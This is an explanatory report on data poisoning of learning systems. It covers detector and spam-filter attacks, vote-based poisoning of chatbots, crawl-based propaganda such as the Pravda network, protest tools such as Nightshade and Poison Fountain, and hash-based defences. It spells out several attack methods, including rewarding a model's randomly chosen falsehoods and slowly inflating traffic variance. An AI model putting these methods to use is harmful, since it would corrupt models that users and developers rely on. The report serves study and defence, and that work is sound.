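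This limit assumes that the attacker knows how the detector works and where its average is, and can add readings but not change or delete any. It also assumes that honest readings stay centred on the original average, all within *r* of it, and that the detector accepts every honest reading, even after the average has moved away. Kloft and Laskov call this last assumption artificial. Once the average had moved by more than 2*r*, a real detector would reject all the honest readings, and nothing would pull the average back. An attacker with less than 75% of the readings might therefore still reach 3*r*.

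To deal with this, Kloft and Laskov added a limit, *α*, on the share of honest readings that the detector may reject. If rejections exceed the limit, the detector returns to a safe earlier state and temporarily stops updating. The largest average shift is then:

*r* × (*ν* + *α*(1 − *ν*)) ÷ ((1 − *ν*)(1 − *α*))

When an attacker controls 10% of the traffic and false alarms are limited to 0.5%, this gives about 0.117*r*, slightly more than the 0.111*r* from the simpler formula.

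The researchers tested the theory on 2,950 ordinary web requests recorded at a research institute. When the attacker controlled all new traffic, each attack required replacing at most 35% of a 250-reading window. When honest traffic continued, the formula predicted that the attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the requests, depending on the attack. In a simulation of an attack predicted to need 15.2%, the attacker failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

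That is good evidence for the formula, but only for a detector that summarises its past data in a single average. A neural network can change its response to one kind of input while hardly changing its responses to others, so clean data on other subjects may not undo the change.

### Spam filters

The best-known early attack on a learning spam filter evaded the filter rather than poisoning it. Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), quoting the BBC, describes how John Graham-Cumming, the author of a filter called POPFile, sent himself the same message 10,000 times with different random words added. Whenever a copy got through, he used it to train a second filter to recognize the words that helped. As described, the attack did not change what the target filter had learned.

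In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, did attack the learning. Their target, SpamBayes, scores each word by how often it occurs in spam and in ordinary mail:

*score* = *s* ÷ (*s* + *h*)

Here, *s* is the share of spam messages that contain the word, and *h* is the share of ordinary messages that do. The attacker sends spam full of everyday words. When the organisation next retrains the filter, perhaps at the end of the week, these messages raise the words' scores.

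Suppose the filter learns from 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 ordinary ones, and a word occurs in 1% of the ordinary messages but only 0.1% of the spam. The word's spam score is about 0.09. If 101 attack messages containing the word are added to the spam, the score rises to about 0.68, before a small adjustment that SpamBayes makes for rare words. The attacker can do this to tens of thousands of words at once. When attack messages made up 1% of the training mail, the filter misclassified 36% of ordinary messages, and the researchers considered it unusable.

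The 1% is a share of messages, and each attack message was very long. When the attack made up 2% of the messages, it contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail, so about 86% of the tokens came from the attack.

A more focused attack needs less text but some knowledge of the victim. For example, a dishonest contractor could send spam containing the names of a competitor and its products, so that the filter hides the competitor's bid. Nelson and colleagues changed the filter's classification of 60% of target messages with 300 attack messages and correct guesses for 30% of the words in each target.

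Spammers don't seem to have been using these methods at the time. Mason (2008) compared the work to a 2004 technical report in *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, and said he had not seen spammers using such attacks.

### Network traffic

The spam attacks can work in a single retraining. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) showed that an attacker can benefit from waiting. They studied a detector that learns the main patterns of variation in a network's traffic and flags traffic that does not fit them. Their attacker, who planned to flood one route through the network, first added irregular junk traffic to that route so that the detector would learn to treat large swings there as normal.

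The researchers tested this on data from Abilene, an American research network, with traffic measurements for every five minutes. The detector normally missed 4% of floods. One week of junk traffic that raised the volume on the route by an average of 10% increased the miss rate to 24%. When the attacker instead raised the volume by 5% from week to week for three weeks, the detector missed half the floods. The researchers call this slow version a "boiling frog" strategy. Letting the detector learn more patterns did not help. A year later, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues developed a defence for this type of detector in *Antidote* (2009).

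Junk traffic of this kind changes how much variation counts as normal, whereas the attack on the web server moved the average. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) covers both attacks with a general model where an attacker with a limited budget for each update can shift the data's mean or increase its variance. It also distinguishes attackers who poison a fixed number of updates from those who continue for as long as the model learns. The boiling frog attack needs only a few poisoned updates, but the attacker on the web server has to keep sending readings, or legitimate traffic will gradually undo the shift.

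### Tay

The public evidence doesn't settle whether Microsoft's chatbot Tay was poisoned, though it is often cited as an example. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it after about 16 hours because it was posting offensive messages. In a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the company said it had built filters, tested the bot with varied groups of users, and expected it to improve through contact with more people. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users.

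According to PCWorld, Microsoft did not explain how the attack worked, but many people believed that users told Tay to repeat phrases, which it then added to its vocabulary. The attack was poisoning if what Tay learned from some users changed its replies to others. If Tay only repeated the phrases on request, the attack was closer to prompt injection. Either way, it happened within a day, so Tay is a better example of unfiltered input than of gradual poisoning.

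### Votes from users

Chat services often let users mark an answer as good or bad, and some providers periodically train their models on these votes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can use the votes to teach a model a falsehood, even though the attacker can't write the answers. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then approves the answer when the model picks the false one. The choice has to be uncertain because the attacker can't approve a falsehood the model never produces, and training has little left to reinforce if the model always produces it.

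The researchers trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 simulated votes. The attacker supplied 10% of the votes, and the rest came from an ordinary feedback dataset. One falsehood described an animal that does not exist. Before the attack, the model chose the false description in 5% of two-option questions. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or 65% if the attacker had also included the question that users would later ask. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

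The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 votes, up to 40% of them poisoned, the model returned to its original answers about the animal and false financial news. In a preliminary test with 10,000 votes, half of them poisoned, 16% of the answers contained the falsehood. The attack worked better on programming. With the standard 200 poisoned votes, the model wrote code with a known security flaw in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model more likely to do something it can already do than to teach it something new.

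The number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share. On two-option questions about false financial news, the unpoisoned model chose the falsehood 34% of the time. After training on 100 poisoned votes and 10,000 honest ones, it chose the falsehood 73% of the time. As with Souly and colleagues' backdoors, extra clean data helped little, probably because honest votes on other subjects do not contradict the falsehood. In the detector, by contrast, every honest reading affects the same average.

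How well the attack works also depends on the training method. Most of these results come from a method that uses separate positive and negative votes. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that compares a preferred answer with a rejected one, the researchers report effects of only 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap with DPO when 10% of the comparisons were poisoned. The models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned comparisons, but that preference carried over only partly to their responses to new prompts.

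Hillel and colleagues trained the model once on a fixed set of votes, so their experiment does not show whether an attacker could strengthen the effect over several updates. If a model in a live service began to repeat a falsehood, the attacker would have more answers to approve, but honest users would also have more chances to reject them. The researchers also confirmed that GPT-5, a much larger commercial model, would make the random choice, but did not train it on the results.

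### Sudden changes after slow poisoning

Gradual poisoning can change a model's answers suddenly. *Layer of Truth* (2025) tested continual pretraining, in which a developer trains an existing language model on more text, and mixed false statements into that text. The model's answers often stayed the same for a long time and then switched quickly to the false version. For instance, a model that had correctly answered "puck" later answered "ball" to direct and true-or-false questions.

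When 10% of the training data was poisoned, models preferred the false answer in only 5–9% of cases, compared with 27–33% when half was poisoned. When all the data was poisoned, a shift became visible after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 100,000 tokens. These poison rates are high for a web attack, but an operator who updates a model on a narrow feed might have much less clean data than a developer who pretrains on the whole web.

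A sudden switch makes monitoring harder. An operator who checks only the model's answers may find nothing wrong for several updates, even though the poison is already moving the model closer to the switch. A better test would measure the probability the model gives to each answer, since these probabilities can shift before the preferred answer changes.

### Repeated crawls

Developers who train a new language model from scratch do not reuse the previous model's weights, but they may reuse much of its data. An attacker could therefore poison successive models in a similar way over years, with each new crawl acting as an update. This is an inference from how developers build datasets, and these experiments have not tested it.

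A planted comment that stays online can enter a dataset at every crawl, and the attacker can add new ones between crawls. A developer who combines old and new crawls keeps the poison from earlier years, although removing duplicates will reduce repeated copies of the same page. Using only recent crawls removes old poison sooner but leaves less old text to dilute new poison.

Filtering can add a feedback loop. If a developer trains a quality classifier on pages that earlier filters accepted, and some of those pages contain planted text, the classifier may become more likely to accept similar text, just as the detector accepts more extreme readings after its average has moved.

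The models' own output can add another. A model with a slight preference for one brand helps people write reviews, they publish the reviews, and the next crawl collects them. If planted text alone shifts each generation by *p*, and a fraction *g* of the previous generation's shift returns through published output, the shift levels off at:

*p* ÷ (1 − *g*)

With *g* at 10%, the final shift would be only about 11% larger than the shift in a single generation. The shift would grow without limit only if *g* reached 100%. The true value of *g* is unknown but probably small for brand preferences. Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed most of this kind of preference from their largest models, and people write much of the text about well-known brands without a model's help.

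### Defences for live feeds

Many standard defences look for a few unusual examples in a mostly clean dataset. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) points out that this approach is poorly suited to continual learning. A model that learns in stages may receive one batch that is mostly poison, even if little of its training data overall is poisoned. An operator therefore has to protect each update as well as the training data as a whole.

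One defense is to limit how much any source can contribute. In Kloft and Laskov's tests, an attacker with less than 5.5% of the traffic could not have got any of the 20 attacks through. On a busy website, even that much traffic might be expensive to produce. The limit is less useful if an attacker can open many accounts, and stricter identity checks cost money and drive away some honest users. A percentage limit also doesn't suit votes on a chatbot's answers, because 100 votes among 10,000 were effective. The operator would instead have to cap the number of votes that one person, or a group acting together, can cast on a subject.

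Limits per source are harder to apply to machinery, where a measurement may come from only one sensor. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) examined attacks on detectors that learn from sensor readings in industrial control systems. Operators can compare related measurements, such as a tank's level and the flow into it, but this requires extra sensors and a good understanding of the plant.

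Another defence is to delay accepting new data. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new readings, for example for 24 hours, until there are enough to estimate how many honest requests the updated detector would reject. This resembles the waiting period that Carlini and colleagues recommended for Wikipedia's snapshots. However, the delay means the model is always a little out of date. If a shop changes its website, the detector may raise false alarms about ordinary customers until the next update. Waiting also does little against poison that looks normal, unless somebody uses the time to test it.

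The test should compare the updated model with both a fixed standard and last week's version. Suppose an operator investigates when traffic on a route rises by more than 10%. An attacker who adds 5% a week will never trigger an alarm based on the previous week's traffic. An alarm based on the original level will go off after two weeks, when the total increase is 10.25%. Rubinstein and colleagues' slow attack would have needed one more week to finish. But legitimate growth of 5% a week would trigger the same alarm, so somebody has to investigate each alarm and occasionally replace the standard with newer data they have checked by hand.

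To test each new message, Nelson and colleagues trained small copies of the spam filter with and without it, then compared the copies on 50 trusted messages. The method identified every message in their broad attack without rejecting any ordinary spam. However, it requires extra training for every message, which would be impractical for a large language model. It also failed against the focused attack, because the test could not include the message the attacker wanted to block, which had not arrived yet. General benchmarks have the same weakness, as Hillel and colleagues found when their poisoned model's test scores were nearly unchanged.

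Nelson and colleagues also tried letting the spam filter adjust its thresholds after each attack. The filter stopped classifying ordinary mail as spam. But even when attack messages made up only 1% of the mail, it marked almost all real spam as "unsure", so users would have had to sort the spam themselves.

With a mathematical guarantee, defenders would not have to guess which attack is coming. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops such guarantees for attackers who adjust their poison as the model learns. One of its tests uses a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer and can guide a chatbot's training. That reward model is a simple weighted sum of features from an existing language model, so the result may not extend to training the chatbot itself.

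If poison gets through, the operator can roll the model back to an earlier version. This works only if the operator has kept a copy from before the attack, and a slow attack may have begun before the oldest copy was made. The model also loses everything it has learned since that copy, and the operator has to remove the poison from the later data before training on it again. If rollback is automatic, attackers could also send enough junk to cause false alarms, repeatedly returning the model to an old state and preventing it from adapting to legitimate changes in the data.

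## Has it happened outside the laboratory?

Nearly all the evidence on poisoned models comes from models that researchers poisoned themselves. To show that an outsider has poisoned a public model, an investigator would have to establish that someone published false data intending to influence models, that the model repeated it, and that the model learned it in training rather than just reading it while answering.

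None of the cases below meets all these conditions for a major commercial model, and no public investigation appears to have confirmed such a case by early October 2026. This is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because companies rarely disclose their training data and a backdoor stays hidden until somebody uses its trigger. Carlini and colleagues found no attack when they searched two image datasets for bought domains. It is unclear from public accounts what Microsoft's Tay learned from its users.

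### Telling training from retrieval

A false answer can look the same whether a chatbot learned it in training or found it through a live search. DFRLab points out that blocking the website can fix the answer only if it came from a search.

The simplest check is to switch search off and ask again. If the false answer disappears, it probably came from a retrieved page. If it remains, the model may have learned the claim, or it may be guessing or going along with a question that assumes the claim is true. An investigator can test for this by asking about similar falsehoods that nobody has published. If the model accepts those just as readily, there is little reason to blame planted text.

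Dates can rule out training as the source of a chatbot's false claim, because a model can't have learned from an article that appeared after its training data was collected. In *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), a report by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, Sadeghi and Blachez describe a chatbot that repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Donald Trump. The chatbot cited an article dated 20 February 2025, and the report was published on 6 March, so the article was about two weeks old at most. That is too recent for a major developer to have trained and released a model on it, so the chatbot must have found the article through search.

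Citations also provide some evidence, but a link shows only that the system retrieved a page, not that the page caused the answer. NewsGuard found that some chatbots correctly rejected a false claim but still cited articles promoting it. A missing link is even weaker evidence, because two of the ten chatbots NewsGuard tested never cited sources.

An investigator who controls the page can also take it down and ask the model the same question again. A claim that came from retrieval should disappear from the model's answers once the search engine drops its copy of the page, while a claim learned in training should remain. This works best with a single harmless test page, because removing one page reveals very little if dozens of other sites carry the same story.

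Researchers can run an open model's weights without search, as DFRLab did with Llama 3.1 405B. Given the first sentence of an RT article, the model reproduced the article, which promoted a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. This shows that a major model learned published falsehoods in training, but there is no evidence that RT wrote the article for models rather than readers. Continuing an article is also different from telling a user that its story is true, and DFRLab did not test whether a finished assistant would do that.

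### How a planted page changes an answer

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, described two conditions that a planted document has to meet to change an answer through retrieval. The search system must select it from everything else in the collection, and the model must then believe it. The chance of success is therefore:

*P(success)* = *P(selected)* × *P(believed, if selected)*

The researchers made each planted passage closely resemble the question they were targeting and included text that supported their false answer. Adding five such passages per question to a collection of millions produced the false answer more than 90% of the time.

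An outsider should expect a much lower success rate on the open web. The researchers knew which question the user would ask and put their passages directly into the collection. Their system gave the model only five passages at a time, so the planted ones could fill all five places. A commercial search engine ranks sites by reputation as well as wording, and an outsider has to guess how people will phrase their questions.

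### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence commercial models involves a group of pro-Russian websites called the Pravda network, or Portal Kombat, which is unrelated to the old Soviet newspaper. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and says TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, runs it. NewsGuard counted 150 domains in dozens of languages. The sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators.

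*A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), by the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, argues that the network "appears" to exist to flood language models with this material, a tactic it calls "LLM grooming". The argument is that articles with so few human readers must be meant for machines. According to NewsGuard's account of the Project's findings, the network published about 20,000 articles every 48 hours, or at least 3.6 million a year, but its Telegram channels had an average of 43 followers. One of its English-language sites had 955 visitors a month, compared with an estimated 14.4 million for RT.

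That inference is plausible, but readership would also be low if the operators had wanted human readers and failed to attract them. Automated translation is cheap, and a large output may impress whoever pays for it. In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the Project's own researchers wrote only of a "potential intent" to influence chatbots.

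John Mark Dougan, an American who fled to Russia and now makes propaganda there, has given more direct evidence of intent. At a public discussion in Moscow in January 2025, he said that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI", and he complained that existing models had learned from Western media. NL Times calls the Pravda network his brainchild, but Viginum attributes it to TigerWeb, and NewsGuard says only that his talk foreshadowed the network's effects on chatbots. His remarks show that a pro-Russian propagandist had the idea, but they don't establish that TigerWeb was carrying it out.

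### Two audits with very different results

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. Its analysts asked about each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about a third of their answers.

A few weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues got a much lower figure, reported in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). On 22 April 2025, they put 13 prompts to the public web versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, running each prompt four times per chatbot in Manchester and four times in Bern. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report, five closely followed obscure stories on Pravda sites, and three concerned well-known claims that reputable media had already debunked.

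| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated a false claim | 33.6% | 5% |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12.4% | 8% |
| Counted as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact, or with only a caveat urging caution | Confirming it |

The two audits differ much less in how often chatbots linked to Pravda than in how often they repeated false claims. The prompts probably explain part of this gap. A third of NewsGuard's prompts deliberately sought misinformation, some with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards, so 33.6% is not the rate to expect from honest questions. NewsGuard also counted answers that repeated a claim with a caveat. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts, and that it mixed repeated claims with claims that the chatbot had flagged as disinformation. The second objection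 is only partly fair, because NewsGuard put clear refutations in a separate category.

The lower figure also has weaknesses. The 416 answers come from 13 prompts repeated 32 times each, so the result depends heavily on which 13 the researchers chose. They tested only in English and on one day, and they describe the study as preliminary.

Neither audit supports the claim that Pravda's output had become part of the models. NewsGuard wrote that 3.6 million articles were "now incorporated in the outputs" of Western AI systems, but the chatbots it tested cited 92 different articles. About 151 of their answers repeated a false claim, while only 56 answers linked to the network. At least 95 of the false answers therefore didn't link to it, although some of these came from chatbots that never show sources.

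The same mismatch appears in the smaller audit, where Alyukov and colleagues counted 21 answers that supported a false claim, only four of which used Pravda links to do so. Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers in both cities, which works out at 14 of the 21. But nearly all the links to Pravda came from Copilot, so Gemini probably wasn't misled by Pravda pages it had just retrieved. It may have found the claims on other sites, learned them in training or agreed with the question. The researchers saw no invented web addresses, and several chatbots made the same mistakes, so they doubt that random invention was the main cause. They did not repeat the prompts with search switched off, a test that could have narrowed the possibilities.

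The audit also gives a rough idea of how often PoisonedRAG's two conditions are met on real services. The chatbots selected a Pravda page in 34 of 416 answers and used it to support a false claim in four of those 34. Most of the other 30 warned that the claim was unverified or connected it with known disinformation. But about a third of them presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which could make an invented story seem like a genuine dispute. Only one answer identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

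Smaller tests also disagree. NL Times reports that the Dutch investigative programme Pointer found ten of the network's falsehoods in Dutch-language answers, most often from Copilot and Mistral. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, found that popular models rarely cited Pravda links. In November 2025, a writer for the University of Technology Sydney retried two of NewsGuard's prompts, and both ChatGPT and Copilot rejected the claims and linked to fact-checks. The writer called this test anecdotal. It also can't show what caused any change, since both the models and the available web pages were different by then.

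### Topics with few reliable pages

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources hardly cover. All 34 links came in answers to NewsGuard's prompts or to the prompts based on obscure Pravda stories. The three prompts about well-known falsehoods produced none, even though the Pravda network had covered those too. A search engine can return more reliable sources when newspapers and fact-checkers have written about a claim, but when only Pravda has, the chatbot may retrieve Pravda or find nothing.

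The pattern is convincing, but it doesn't rule out an attempt to manipulate the chatbots, because a data void explains only why a system selects a page and not why somebody published it. An operation that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids whether or not it looks for them. The researchers accept that a campaign could target voids on purpose, but they argue that Pravda would then concentrate on obscure stories instead of translating everything. Lawfare similarly distinguishes deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems from falsehoods that reach search results because other sites have repeated them widely.

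More importantly, links show only what a model retrieved from the web. A model that had learned Pravda's claims in training could repeat them without linking to anything, so a low number of links does not rule out poisoned training data. The audit is good evidence that English-speaking users with ordinary questions were unlikely to see Pravda's stories in spring 2025, but it provides much less evidence about what the models had learned.

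The effects of retrieval may also vary by language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of 118 million state media articles from the FineWeb datasets. When systems retrieved articles that governments aimed at foreign audiences, their answers to the same question differed more from one language to another.

### Whether Pravda has entered training data

Pravda's pages have reached Common Crawl, the archive that many developers start from when they gather training data. DFRLab found 37 English-language Pravda articles there in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The network makes collection easy by publishing a sitemap, a list of its pages that crawlers can follow. But DFRLab could not test whether a model had memorised the articles, because the training data of the largest suitable open model, Llama 3.1 405B, ended in December 2023, before the network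 published most of its articles.

DFRLab nevertheless concludes that this material will "almost certainly" skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. This conclusion is stronger than its evidence supports. In the Dolma 3 dataset, about one in 80 crawled documents reached the final training mix, and at that rate only about 500 of the 40,000 articles would remain. DFRLab also cites Souly and colleagues' result with 250 documents, but those documents taught models to respond to a rare trigger, whereas Pravda's claims about the war in Ukraine compete with an enormous amount of other reporting.

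Wikipedia could be another route. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), produced with the Finnish company CheckFirst, found 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Nearly half were in the Russian edition, 580 in the Ukrainian and 133 in the English. These links can make the network look more reputable to readers and perhaps to search engines. But many supported biographies or chronologies of the war, and a link doesn't show that the sentence beside it is false. On X, users had cited Pravda sites in 153 of the notes that add context to other people's posts, mostly to debunk something.

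In the same investigation, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini about Pravda content, and none of the chatbots warned them about the network. DFRLab called this a "simple test" and gave no error rate. The test shows that the chatbots failed to judge sources, but, like the audits, it can't show whether they learned the content in training or retrieved it while answering.

At least one developer has acted on the threat. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the report on a multilingual model, describes removing the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions from the training data. The developers knew of no one who had previously filtered out Russian state propaganda in this way.

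### State media that models have learned from

The strongest evidence that published propaganda changes commercial models concerns text that governments probably wrote for human readers. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines six studies, five of them about China. The researchers began with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed Chinese government scripts and about 199,000 articles from an app that promotes approved political content. They searched for long overlaps with these articles in CulturaX, an open training dataset based largely on Common Crawl.

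About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese-language part and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain, because other sites had copied the text. A developer who blocked official sites would miss most of the matching documents.

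The researchers next looked for signs of this text in commercial models whose training data is secret. They picked 20-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles, gave the models the first ten words of each and checked whether they supplied the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web. Messing, one of the researchers, later reported that newer models completed substantially more.

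A further experiment by Waight and colleagues tested whether such text could change a model's answers. They continued the pretraining of Llama 2, which had been trained on little Chinese text, on one of three collections: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar subjects, or general Chinese web text. All three made the model's answers more favourable to the Chinese government, but scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while the model trained on scripted news denied it and described the country as a people's democracy.

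The researchers couldn't run this experiment on commercial models, so they compared the models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. The companion website by Waight and colleagues reports that in a blind test, nine people judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. The researchers then examined 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of a particular language. Models tended to describe a government more favourably in the local language if the country had less press freedom.

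Each result has other possible explanations. Chinese speakers may write more favourably about China without any government script, and censorship may matter as much as propaganda because it removes criticism from the web. The comparison between countries shows only a correlation. The researchers acknowledge that no single study is decisive, and they base their argument on how well the six studies fit together. The training experiment supports that argument best, because it compared scripted news with other news about similar events and found a difference.

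If Waight and colleagues are right, training has already carried state propaganda into the answers of widely used models. They believe this influence has so far been an indirect, unintended side effect of governments trying to persuade their own citizens, so it lacks the intent that poisoning requires. But they warn that governments now have a reason to do it on purpose. Smaller languages may be especially exposed, since *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* found that state media supplied up to 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur.

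### Poisoning as protest

The makers of protest tools state their intent openly. Nightshade, which researchers at the University of Chicago released in January 2024, makes small changes to an artist's pictures before the artist puts them online. An altered picture of a dog still looks like a dog to a person, but to a model in training it looks more like something else, such as a cat. If enough altered pictures carry the caption "dog", the model may start drawing cats when someone asks for dogs. The researchers say they want to make training on unlicensed pictures costly enough that companies will pay artists for permission, not to destroy image generators.

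There is no public confirmation that Nightshade, a tool that alters pictures to disrupt AI training, has damaged a commercial image generator. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that fewer than 100 altered pictures can spoil the output of the image generator Stable Diffusion XL for one prompt, and that people downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. The download count does not show how many altered pictures artists published, or whether a company trained on them. Zhang and colleagues also cite researchers who weakened protections of this kind by adapting the training or enlarging the pictures first.

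Poison Fountain, which appeared in January 2026, has a more hostile purpose than Nightshade, whose makers want artists to be able to bargain with AI companies. Poison Fountain's anonymous makers describe machine intelligence as a threat to the human species and say they want to damage it. They invite website owners to pass the project's faulty text and code to visiting AI crawlers, with the aim of making AI models worse.

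Data poisoning is still a small part of the protest against AI. Zhang and colleagues collected posts from 25 Reddit communities up to June 2026 and identified 3,312 actions against AI that people had discussed or reported. Only 4.6% of all actions involved data poisoning, although 55.8% of those in the communities devoted to the conflict targeted crawling or pretraining data, mostly by altering images. Poison Fountain's community had 306 posts, while the largest anti-AI community had 47,035. Many more people block AI crawlers instead. By July 2025, more than a million customers of the internet company Cloudflare had chosen to do so.

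Some of the protest material has entered collections of web text used to train AI models. Common Crawl held 564 different documents from three addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit, and one tarpit page reached FineWeb. Nobody has shown that a model learned anything from this material.

The main objection to these protests is that they may hurt the wrong people. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that the greatest danger is to specialised systems in places such as hospitals and banks, which often learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks. A patient who gets bad advice from such a system had no part in collecting anyone's work. Writing about propaganda, DFRLab notes that small developers and makers of open models rely more on public data and are less likely to filter it thoroughly. Protests against the largest companies could therefore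 do the most damage to small competitors.

This objection is stronger against Poison Fountain than against Nightshade. An altered drawing still serves its human viewers and affects only developers who train on it. Poison Fountain's invented facts and broken code can also mislead people who come across them and assistants that retrieve them. But protesters can reply that developers choose to train on material they haven't checked, and that asking crawlers to stay away doesn't always work.

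No court appears to have ruled on whether tools of this kind are legal. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation by knowingly transmitting information. A prosecutor might argue that this covers text written to spoil a model, and intent would be easier to prove if a project openly declared that aim. A website owner could answer that the crawler copied the text without an invitation and that the developer decided how to use it. Artists who alter their own pictures probably have a better defence than someone who uploads faulty code to a shared repository, where other people may use it. Courts are still deciding when developers may train on copyrighted work without permission, which could affect how they view the artists' side.

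## How can a developer check where data came from and that it has not been changed?

A developer can check whether a file has changed since the curator saw it by comparing it with a record made when the data was collected, but can't stop outsiders from altering their own web pages. For datasets that list picture addresses, that record can be a cryptographic hash. For Wikipedia's snapshots, the defence depends on timing. Ordinary crawled pages often have no earlier record to compare with.

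### Checking a download against its hash

Suppose a curator adds the picture from the camping-stove review to a dataset. The check then has four steps:

1. The curator downloads the picture and computes its hash, for example with SHA-256, a standard function that turns a file of any size into 256 bits.
2. The curator publishes the hash beside the picture's address and caption.
3. Later, the developer's software downloads whatever is at that address and computes the hash of the new file.
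4. If the two hashes differ, the software discards the file.

Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one. So someone who buys the stove site's expired domain can make the developer lose the picture, but can't replace it with another.

Checking pictures against stored hashes takes little computing or storage. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so hashes for 5.5 billion pictures, the size of Re-LAION-5B, would fill about 176 gigabytes. The pictures need more than a thousand times as much space. If one processor core hashes 500 megabytes a second, it can check 300 terabytes of pictures in about a week.

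The check's bigger drawback is that it discards most pictures. Carlini and colleagues obtained the original Conceptual Captions 3M files, downloaded in 2018, and compared them with files downloaded from the same addresses in 2023. Of the 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those had the original hash. A developer who enforced the check would keep 38% of the pictures still online, or a third of the original dataset.

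Most of the other 1.8 million had probably changed for harmless reasons, because websites often resize, crop or recompress pictures, or replace them with sharper versions. An attacker with $1,000 could have replaced at least 0.08% of the dataset, or about 2,600 pictures. To guard against an attack of that size, the developer would have to discard nearly 700 times as many pictures.

Curators could keep some of these pictures usable. The NSA advises them to download the listed data again from time to time, examine any changes, and either remove the changed data from the list or flag it for review. A curator who approved a changed picture could then publish a new hash for it. But at five seconds a picture, checking 1.8 million would take 2,500 hours, and Re-LAION-5B is more than 1,600 times the size of Conceptual Captions 3M.

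A developer could also choose to discard changed pictures only when their domain has been registered again since the dataset came out. Carlini and colleagues used this test to search for past attacks, and in Conceptual Captions 3M it flagged only three of the domains with more than ten pictures. Used as a filter, it would keep nearly all the harmlessly altered pictures, but it would let through pictures replaced by the original owner or by someone who had broken into the site.

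### Why looser fingerprints can be fooled

A perceptual hash is a fingerprint that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. A typical method shrinks the picture and records a coarse pattern of light and dark. Two pictures count as the same if their patterns nearly match, so this check would probably accept most of the 1.8 million pictures that an exact hash rejects.

However, many different pictures share each coarse pattern. An attacker can slightly adjust a poisoned picture until its pattern matches the original's and it passes the check. Carlini and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers fooled perceptual hashes, and they conclude that switching to a perceptual hash would not meaningfully prevent split-view poisoning. It would still stop an attacker who didn't know about the check or lacked the skill to get around it. Carlini and colleagues leave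 the question of how much protection it gives in practice to later research.

Carlini and colleagues originally studied ten datasets. The table shows what each one offered by the time of the final version of their paper. By then, the maintainers of six had added exact hashes after the warning.

| Datasets | Fingerprints of the pictures |
|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M, LAION-2B-en, LAION-2B-multi, LAION-1B-nolang | SHA-256 hashes, added after the warning |
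| FaceScrub, PubFig | Cryptographic hashes from before the warning |
| COYO-700M | Perceptual hashes only |
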